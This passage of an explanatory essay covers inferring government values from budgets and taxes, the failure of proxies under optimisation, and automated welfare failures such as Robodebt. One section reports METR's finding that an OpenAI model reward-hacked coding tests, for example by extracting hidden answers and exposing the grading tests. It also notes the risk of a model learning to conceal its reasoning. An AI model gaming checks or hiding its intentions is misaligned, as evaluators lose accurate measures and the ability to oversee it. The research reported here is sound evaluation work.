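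Hendren varied the assumed size of people's responses to taxes and still found higher weights for the poor, though the size of the gap changed. He also warns that the weights are specific to one tax system at one time. A study of France found weights close to zero for people with the highest incomes.

He himself treats the weights as the price of moving money between income groups through taxes, so his use of them doesn't depend on Congress having intended them or believing that a poor person's dollar matters more. Average household income grew by about $18,300 from 1979 to 2012. Using the weights, he estimates that the growth would have been about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to spread it evenly.

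### What Dutch parties proposed

A party's election programme is closer to a statement by one group than a tax code, which is the work of many legislatures. CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy institute, has calculated the effects of the parties' programmes before each national election since 1986. The major parties volunteer detailed proposals, and politicians quote the results in debates.

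Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016), in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, applied the inverse-optimum method to the 2002 election programmes of the left-wing Socialist Party, the centre-left Labour Party, the centre-right Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. The Socialist Party wanted to raise benefits for people without work by 5 per cent and set a top tax rate of 72 per cent on incomes above €213,358. The VVD wanted to cut the existing top rate by 3 percentage points.

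All four parties, especially the left-wing ones, gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, but they all gave the most weight to people on middle incomes. This is because people lost a rising share of each extra euro to taxes and withdrawn benefits as their income increased to about €30,000, the most common income. In tax theory, a government that cared most about the poor would make that share fall over the same range. The result held when Zoutman and colleagues raised or lowered people's assumed responses by half, and when they analysed single people and couples separately.

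An earlier version of *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (2017) also found slightly negative weights for the richest people. Taken literally, this means the parties would have counted a euro gained by a top earner as a loss to society. The weights were negative because the parties' top tax rates were so high that lowering them would have raised revenue. This result disappears if people respond to taxes half as strongly as assumed, and the published version describes the weights as close to zero.

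Zoutman and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation other than spite. CPB reported the effects of tax changes on the budget without counting changes in behaviour, so a higher top rate would have looked to a party as if it raised money. The parties may have wanted the revenue for other people and been wrong about how to get it.

The method can also attribute values to a party that probably just chose a round number. The Socialist Party wanted to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, so the calculation implies that the party cared much more about families just below €90,000 than about those just above.

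The parties' weights differed very little from each other, or from those in the tax system they all wanted to change. Zoutman and colleagues conclude that the heated debate about redistribution was mostly empty talk. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because parties that expect to negotiate a coalition may keep their proposals moderate, and all four started from existing law, much as agencies start from last year's budget. Some of the values in their programmes may therefore be those of earlier parliaments. The economists also acknowledge that politicians, like voters, may misunderstand taxes, for example by confusing the average rate with the rate on the next euro. In that case, they write, the calculated weights would no longer show what the parties wanted.

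### Working backwards from results

Castañeda, Chávez-Juárez and Guerrero (2019), in *How do governments determine policy priorities?*, start from a country's results instead of its taxes or spending. They used development indicators, such as measures of health and schooling, for 117 countries over 11 years. In their model, a government divides money among many policy areas, and the official in charge of each area spends some of it properly and diverts the rest. Success in one area can also help another, as when better schools improve the labour market. Each indicator follows the rule

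new level = old level + γ × (target − old level) × (money properly spent + help from other areas)

where γ sets the speed of change. The simulated government keeps reallocating money, and its officials learn how much they can divert without getting caught, until the indicators reach their targets. The researchers treat the resulting allocation as an estimate of the real government's priorities.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose γ is 0.1, an indicator stands at 0.5 and its target is 0.8. If the terms in the last bracket add up to 0.6, the indicator rises by 0.018. The government might have allocated 0.6 to this area with no help from others. It might have allocated 0.4 and received 0.2 in help, or allocated 0.8, lost half to corruption and received 0.2 in help. The indicator rises by the same amount in each case, although the government's priorities are very different.

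Castañeda and colleagues choose between such possibilities by estimating the links between areas from data and simulating how officials behave. They report that their model reproduces known patterns linking corruption and development, which is some evidence for the model overall but not for the priorities it infers for any one country. They also have to supply the targets, and if a government was never aiming at those targets, the inferred priorities are not its own.

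In *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019), Guerrero and Castañeda compared Mexico's priorities with those it would need in order to follow the paths of 22 early members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their index of coherence was negative in every case, least so for Italy and most so for Japan. In both comparisons, Mexico seemed to spend too little in most areas and too much in a few, including tuberculosis. "Too much" here means that estimated spending exceeds what the model recommends for a country trying to become more like Italy or Japan, not that Mexicans care too much about tuberculosis patients.

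### One value or two?

All these methods have the same difficulty, which an invented case illustrates. A transport ministry funds a £50 million road safety scheme and refuses a clean-air scheme that costs the same.

| | Road scheme (funded) | Clean-air scheme (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, according to published research | 25 | 50 |
| Cost per life on that estimate | £2 million | £1 million |
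| Lives that officials expected to save | 25 | 20 |
| Cost per life as officials saw it | £2 million | £2.5 million |

An outsider who has only the published research will conclude that the ministry values preventing a road death at £2 million or more and preventing a death from pollution at less than £1 million. The ministry then seems to care far more about road deaths. Under the officials' own forecasts, however, any single value between £2 million and £2.5 million explains both decisions.

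The law may also explain the two decisions. If Parliament set aside the money for roads, the ministry could not have spent it on clean air even if it wanted to. Or the two schemes may have been part of a bargain in which the minister accepted another department's choice of road in return for support on something else. In that case, no one person held the values the two decisions seem to express.

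An investigator can test some of these explanations by looking for the forecasts officials had when they made the decision, checking which budget the money came from, and seeing what the ministry does when the evidence changes. If officials accept the estimate of 50 lives, have money they can lawfully use, and still refuse the scheme, a low forecast can't be the reason.

But beliefs and values are not always separate. The officials may have expected to save only 20 lives because they ignored any study that lacked very strong proof. If they accepted weaker proof for road safety, that was a value judgement, even though it would appear in the records as a low forecast.

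### Preferences or mistakes?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this difficulty is more general than a shortage of records. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a computer system observes what a person does and infers the objective function behind it. They describe behaviour as the product of two things:

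behaviour = planner(objective)

The planner is whatever turns a person's objective into behaviour, including her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any objective, some planner would produce that behaviour from that objective.

Applied to the ministry, the result allows at least these readings:

- The ministry wants to save lives and underestimated the clean-air scheme.
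- The ministry wants exactly the decisions it made, and it carried them out perfectly.
- The ministry wants the opposite of what the first reading supposes, and it always picks the option that is worst by its own standards.

They all fit the record perfectly. Another fifty years of budgets wouldn't rule any of them out, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

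Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of the ministry's behaviour favours the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe an explanation. The explanation that the ministry wants whatever it did needs a program little longer than a list of what it did. The sensible reading needs a description of both the ministry's aims and its mistakes. Reversing both the aims and the planner adds hardly anything to the program, so the perverse reading is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because the length of a program depends on the computer language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

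People nevertheless work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Almost anyone would reject the perverse reading at once, because officials seldom want people to die. That assumption is sound, but it doesn't come from the budget. Official forecasts and speeches can help too, but the reader has to assume that the officials meant what they said.

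The recommendations of a system trained on past budgets can depend on what its developers assume past officials believed. Suppose the ministry trains one on many pairs of decisions like the one in the table, using the published estimates of lives saved. It then considers a new clean-air scheme that would cost £1.5 million per life saved. If the developers assume that past officials believed the published estimates, the system will infer that a death from pollution counts for less than half as much as one on the road, and it will recommend rejecting the scheme. If they assume that officials expected only two-fifths of the published benefit from clean air, it will infer a single value of at least £2 million for both kinds of death and recommend the scheme.

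Both versions fit the past decisions equally well, so the developers cannot choose between them by testing accuracy on old budgets. They could instead train the system to imitate past decisions without inferring any values, but it would repeat the officials' mistakes. To prevent this, someone has to identify the mistakes, which requires a view of what the ministry ought to value.

### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

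A government can also state its values and invite people to compare them with its spending. New Zealand's Labour-led government under Jacinda Ardern presented its first Wellbeing Budget in 2019. A 2020 law required governments to state the wellbeing objectives behind each budget and required the Treasury to report on the nation's wellbeing every four years.

The best-known item in New Zealand's 2019 Wellbeing Budget was a package of about NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. Spread over several years, it came to less than 1 per cent of annual government spending. Most of the rest went on schools, hospitals and pensions that any government would have kept paying for, so a fairer test of sincerity than this share is how the government used the money it was free to move, and whether services improved. The political scientist Natalia Albert writes in *Set the money aside and Budget Day is where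 a government tells* (2026) that the budget was "a values declaration with a very estimated price tag", and that the government struggled to put it into practice.

The National-led government that took office in 2023 decided to drop both duties. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) proposed repealing them while requiring fuller disclosure of financial risks and of the revenue lost through tax breaks. The bill became the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, governments still have to set out broad strategic priorities for the budget but have more freedom in how they describe them.

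Officials had also considered keeping the Wellbeing Report or merging it with two other long-term reports. In the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) on the bill, they said removing the report would have the least impact because it went beyond the Treasury's financial role and duplicated other work. The New Zealand Initiative, a business-funded think tank, supported the repeal. WEAll Aotearoa, which campaigns for a wellbeing economy, called the repeal a significant step backward in its *Public Finance Act Submission*.

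Repealing the duty to state values is different from abandoning those values. Albert argues that the new government makes a moral claim of its own when it talks about "responsibility". From the spending in the last two budgets, she also concludes that it wants a bigger military, a smaller state and a better deal for business, at the expense of climate policy and care work.

Albert stood for a rival party in 2023, but the main weakness of her reading, as in the invented case, is that spending depends on beliefs as well as values. A government that spends more on defence may value security more than the last one did, or it may value security equally and believe that the world has become more dangerous. Her conclusion about care work would be stronger if ministers had expected the harm she describes and gone ahead anyway.

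Funding can also outlast the values that first justified it. If a clinic that opened under the 2019 package stays open, its funding becomes part of the base for later budgets. Someone inferring values from the 2027 accounts might then attribute that funding to the priorities of ministers who had dropped the wellbeing objectives. In its submission against the bill, the Disabled Persons Assembly warned that the repeal would also reduce the data available on disabled people's lives (DPA, 2025). Researchers would need such data to find out whether spending justified on wellbeing grounds had improved anyone's wellbeing.

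## What happens when a stated objective is optimised?

A government that states its objectives can also reward people for meeting them or program a computer to pursue them. Either way, someone has to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A proxy that is reliable while people only observe it may stop being reliable once they try to raise it.

### When a measure becomes a target

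Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to fail when someone relies on it for control, because the people whose behaviour produces the pattern change what they do in response. The British economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson from attempts to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. In past data, the money supply and prices had moved together. When the authorities began to control the money supply, banks and their customers changed how they lent and saved, and the relationship broke down.

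In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics. He argued that the more a decision depends on a statistic, the more pressure people feel to corrupt the statistic, and the more they distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Test scores are a good guide to what pupils know if teachers teach normally, but a worse one if teachers drill pupils for the test. The drilling may also leave pupils with a poorer education.

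### Targets in the English health service

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied an ambitious target system for health care in England, which they called "targets and terror". From 2001 the Department of Health gave each health organisation a yearly star rating, a published score that combined about 50 kinds of target. Managers of organisations with poor scores risked public shaming and dismissal.

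| Target | Reported improvement | How some organisations gamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than 4 hours in the department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside; cancelled operations while officials were measuring |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70% by 2003 | Recorded times of 8 to 9 minutes as less than 8 |
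| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England did by March 2003 | Altered waiting lists |

The rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, is a useful comparison. In March 2003, 10 per cent of patients on the waiting list in Scotland had waited more than 12 months, compared with 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only when the target began to count towards the ratings. The rewards and penalties clearly changed what organisations did or reported.

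Nobody systematically checked the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Auditors found that nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though some of the staff were only following incorrect procedures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits got shorter, though by less than the official figures imply. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by Bevan's university, the LSE, has no doubt that the approach worked on waiting times.

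The worst harm was in care that the targets did not cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying its waiting times. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to its records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

A minister who knows only that a hospital met its targets cannot tell whether it performed well in all areas, neglected care that wasn't measured, met the targets in a way that defeated their purpose, or made up the data. Even honest managers may have a reason to hold back if next year's target depends on this year's result. For this reason, a wise Soviet factory director exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

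### What the objective leaves out

Something similar to the eye clinic's neglect can happen whenever an optimiser pursues some goods and ignores others that draw on the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how far the damage can go. In their model, a person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each. The goods compete for limited resources. She gives a machine an objective function that names only some of them, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score:

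true value = U(all goods)

score = V(named goods only)

limit: C(all goods) ≤ 0

Suppose a council has 100 units of money to divide among four services, and the value of each service is the square root of what it receives. The stated objective includes only two of the services, and the council starts by giving those two less than they need.

| Units for each named service | Units for each omitted service | Score | True value |
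|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every step, but the true value peaks at the even split and then falls. Moving the last two units raises the score by about 0.1 and lowers the true value to residents by almost 2. An optimiser that stopped slightly early would avoid much of the loss, but the score provides no basis for stopping there.

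Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every good omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the machine could raise its score further by taking a little from that good and giving it to one the objective includes.

Their main theorem shows that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the goods far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or not worth it, for example because each good matters less the more of it people have, while the resources needed for each extra unit never fall towards zero. The second is that at least one omitted good can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any given level, whichever goods the objective includes and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

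The council example doesn't meet the second condition, because a service cannot receive less than nothing. Suppose instead that a machine keeps drawing on an omitted good that can go on deteriorating. The first transfer brings a benefit of 8 and damage of 1, and each later transfer brings half the benefit and twice the damage of the one before. After two transfers people are better off by 9, and an official who evaluated the scheme then would call it a success. After four they are back where they started, and after ten they are worse off by about 1,000.

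The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, and it assumes a machine that can keep shifting resources indefinitely. Most agencies run out of money, time or legal authority before reaching that point. But the theorem holds even if nobody cheats or wants to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted goods, so that any rise in a suitably designed score is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do, because there are probably many omitted goods and some are unknown.

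The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, the person names the goods that would currently benefit her most per unit of resources. This guarantees an improvement as long as the machine acts slowly compared with how fast she can react, it does not waste resources, and she remains free to change its objective. If it may waste resources, she gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

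Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible result. Suppose the council's four services receive 64, 16, 16 and 4 units, for a true value of 18. The person tells the machine to consider only the best-funded and worst-funded services and leave the others alone. It gives those two 34 units each, which raises the true value to 19.7. In each of the next two rounds she names another unequal pair, and every service ends up with 25 units. The objective is incomplete in every round, but the final result is the same as a complete objective would have produced.

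She can choose each pair only if she knows how all four services are doing. Long-term projects often lack this information. A water company can revise its objective each year and still drain an aquifer if nobody measures the groundwater.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Optimising an objective can mislead even when the objective includes everything that matters, because the options' scores are only estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning each is right on average. Choosing projects this way may explain some of the cost overruns on large public projects.

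Suppose ten road schemes are each worth exactly £100 million, and analysts estimate each value with a standard error of £10 million. By chance alone, the highest estimate will average about £115 million. Choosing that scheme does no harm in itself, because all ten are equally good. But a government that pays £110 million for it, expecting a gain of £5 million, will lose £10 million.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then for equally good options

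average overrating = standard error × average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve

| Options compared (n) | Average overrating of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 3 | £8.5 million |
| 10 | £15.4 million |
| 100 | £25.1 million |
| 1,000 | £32.4 million |

A computer that scores 1,000 plans will therefore overrate its winner by about twice as much as a team comparing ten. The effect is weaker if some options are better than others. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007) for three options, the average overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard errors if the true values are one standard error apart, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If the true values are three standard errors apart, the overrating almost disappears.

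The curse does more harm if some estimates are rougher than others. A rough estimate is more likely to be far too high, so the decision-maker tends to choose options she knows little about. Long horizons make this worse, because estimates of distant effects have larger errors, and doubling the standard error doubles the overestimate. Long horizons also weaken feedback. A hospital that keeps choosing disappointing suppliers will notice within a year or two and become more sceptical, but a ministry that chooses a flood barrier for 2100 may never find out whether it overestimated the benefits.

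Analysts can correct for the curse by moving each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind:

corrected estimate = typical value + w × (estimate − typical value)

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

Suppose the true values of comparable options are typically £100 million, with a standard deviation (the "spread") of £10 million. One scheme has an estimate of £130 million with a standard error of £20 million, which shrinks to £106 million. Another has a more careful estimate of £115 million with a standard error of £5 million, which shrinks to £112 million, so the scheme with the lower initial estimate is the better choice.

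*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that this correction removes the bias only if the assumptions about typical values are right. Planners can base those assumptions on records of past roads or dams. For a project with no close precedent, planners must also guess the typical value, and people who disagree about the project will probably disagree about that value too.

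### Predicting cost instead of need

Proxies can also fail without gaming or unusual luck. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had one large hospital's records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015.

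The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It predicted costs well, and Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

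Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for Black patients to get to a doctor, and that discrimination and mistrust reduce the care they receive. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate their needs, even though the software did not use race as an input. The researchers calculated that if the hospital had chosen equally ill patients regardless of race, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

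They then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three versions predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how much the choice of outcome mattered.

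Doctors could also decide whether to enrol patients with lower scores, but this made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it replaced predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health. By their measure, this reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The new index may still miss some illness, because a condition enters a patient's record only if someone diagnoses it.

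### When AI systems exploit the scoring

In AI research, reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found so much of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's ability reliably. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks.

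METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task does not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

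| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures its skill at exploiting the test. METR concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but that conclusion relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

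The model also cheated outside METR's tests. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model cheated on some tasks.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that is caught cheating less often could be more worrying, because it might behave better or training might have made it better at avoiding detection. A minister has the same difficulty interpreting a hospital's report that it met every target.

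OpenAI addresses this risk by not training the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions, which would make the reasoning less useful as a measure of them.

### Would a broader objective solve the problem?

Designers can often improve a bad objective. Changing what the health algorithm predicted removed most of its measured bias. In the council example, naming a third service would raise the true value from 14.1 to 17.3, and naming all four would eliminate the loss from optimisation. But someone has to notice what is missing, which Obermeyer and colleagues could do because they had medical records that measured illness separately from cost. Inferring the missing goods from past decisions is difficult because the same decisions fit many different sets of values.

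A longer list of targets is not always better. The star ratings already included about 50 kinds of target, and some patients still lost their sight. Bevan and Hood cite a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which both a few good measures and many poor ones lead to serious distortion if important parts of the work go unmeasured.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that adding even a small reward for a useful step can lead an optimiser to abandon the goal it serves. Suppose an agency earns 100 points for finishing a flood barrier, then has nothing to plan or build for fifty years. It also earns 5 points for every year it spends planning a barrier. Finishing quickly earns about 2 points a year on average, while planning forever earns 5, so the agency scores highest if it never builds anything.

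Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect their theorem with a broader 2019 argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists have long recognised that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every event, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. A landowner who hires someone to clear a field by Friday doesn't have to forbid burning down the neighbour's barn, because the contractor already knows it isn't allowed and a court would agree. A machine given only the written objective lacks this background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on shared norms and institutions.

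This is more promising than trying to list everything in advance, but it works best where people already agree. Almost everyone would supply the same missing term about the barn. But economists still dispute how much weight to give the interests of people living in 2126, and no custom or court can supply an agreed weight.

A system also has to follow the terms it is given. METR's definition of cheating includes using methods that the task had ruled out, so a missing term was not always the problem. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer wording may help. But people break clear contracts too, which is why the law relies on inspections, evidence and penalties as well as good drafting.

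## What have governments already handed to automated systems?

Governments already use automated systems for work ranging from searching old files to demanding money from people on benefits. Some of these uses leave more for an official to do than others.

| What the system does | What the official still does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finds information | Reads it and judges what it means | Searching past budget requests for similar programmes |
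| Forecasts | Decides how to respond | Estimating next year's tax revenue |
| Recommends | Accepts or rejects the suggestion | Scoring reports of child abuse for investigation |
| Decides | Handles complaints | Issuing a debt notice |

A system's label doesn't always show which row it belongs in. An official who has two minutes to review each recommendation and cannot see the reasons for it will probably approve nearly all of them, so the system is in effect deciding.

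Inquiries and court cases have documented three serious failures in detail, all in welfare programmes. None involved AI that writes text, and one resulted from a single step of arithmetic, a division.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. Tax records often show only a total for a longer period. From 2015 the government ran a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, that spread the total evenly:

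assumed fortnightly income = income in the tax record ÷ number of fortnights the record covers

If the assumed income was higher than the person had reported, the system could calculate a debt. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of work and claims benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. (These figures are invented.) Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$75. Over her 13 fortnights on benefits, she appears to owe A$5,525, though she owes nothing.

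An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

Staff had used averaging before, but they had also examined the person's file and asked employers for information. According to the inquiry's account, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the department could now act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to supply details to contradict the figure, or face a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty. When the evidence was missing, the government made the recipient pay for the error, which was a value judgement about the burden of proof, like the one about who must show that a waste site is safe.

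Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of people affected at more than 440,000 and reports links to several suicides.

The government was slow to correct the scheme even though the fault was easy to demonstrate. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases during those years. In 2020 the government agreed to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero. Ministers had promoted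 the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. A further settlement in September 2025 brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion.

Few people have answered for it personally. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and later found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The commission did not refer either person for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

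Robodebt began as a budget measure, so its expected savings were a forecast. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that departments document the assumptions and data behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department to test.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs and the parents pay the rest. For years the tax authority, which ran the benefit, reclaimed a family's entire payment if the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share. A family that received €10,000 but had no receipts for €300 of its own contribution would have had to repay all of it, while a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a few hundred euros. The authority also refused many families a manageable repayment plan, on the grounds that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

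From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection regulator ruled in 2020 that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The repayment rule rested on the value judgement that deterring fraud justified ruining families who had made small mistakes, while the model rested on a different one, that foreign nationality was a reason for suspicion.

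The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of families in 2017, and a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet, which called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government, resigned in January 2021, two months before an election. Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the election. Prosecutors decided not to pursue a case against the tax authority.

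A second parliamentary inquiry looked at the wider treatment of people accused of benefit fraud. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes first that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

### Home care in Arkansas

The US state of Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed people with severe disabilities in their own homes. Nurses used to assess each person and recommend a number of hours. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a set allowance of hours.

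In the resulting court case, summarised in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs alleged that the change had cut their hours of help by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32. The average covers only the plaintiffs. Several thousand people used the programme and some gained hours, so the case does not show how many people the algorithm harmed.

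The algorithm contained judgements about which answers count as need and how much help each level of need deserves. The state had a fair argument for using one, because two nurses may give the same person different numbers of hours, while an algorithm treats people with the same answers alike. But a nurse can notice things that aren't on the questionnaire, such as a bathroom that a wheelchair can't enter.

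In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. A judge struck down the rule in May 2018 because the department had not given proper public notice of the change, and the state replaced the system the following year. The department was the defendant, and the case concerned its procedures, not any official's conduct.

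### Was the policy or the automation at fault?

To separate the two causes, we can ask what would have happened if careful officials had applied the same rules by hand.

In Australia, an official who averaged the student's income by hand would have reached the same false debt of A$5,525. The error and the illegality both came from the policy, and automation repeated them in many more cases. The department had been carrying out roughly 20,000 checks a year, and Robodebt raised that to about 20,000 a week by removing the staff work that had previously caught mistakes. The policy and the automation are hard to separate completely, because the promised savings depended on not paying staff to telephone employers.

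In the Netherlands, the repayment rule would have ruined a family whether a person or a computer had selected its file. The model influenced which families were selected, and it made those selections harder to question because staff who reviewed a high-scoring application did not learn what had raised the score.

Arkansas is the clearest case of a fault in the automation itself. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. A nurse would not have made the same mistake with every patient who had the condition. But the fixed allowances were a policy, and correct software would still have cut some people's care.

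A better computer system would therefore have prevented only some of this harm. An accurate system might even have prolonged Robodebt, if fewer absurd letters had led to less public criticism of a rule that was still unlawful.

### Choosing what to cancel in the United States

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group President Trump created, used a chatbot to help choose which grants to cancel. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, books and museums. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million.

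Two DOGE staff members directed the cuts to humanities grants. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. They asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters, and did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) in the prompt. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that the staff acknowledged they had not examined the applications.

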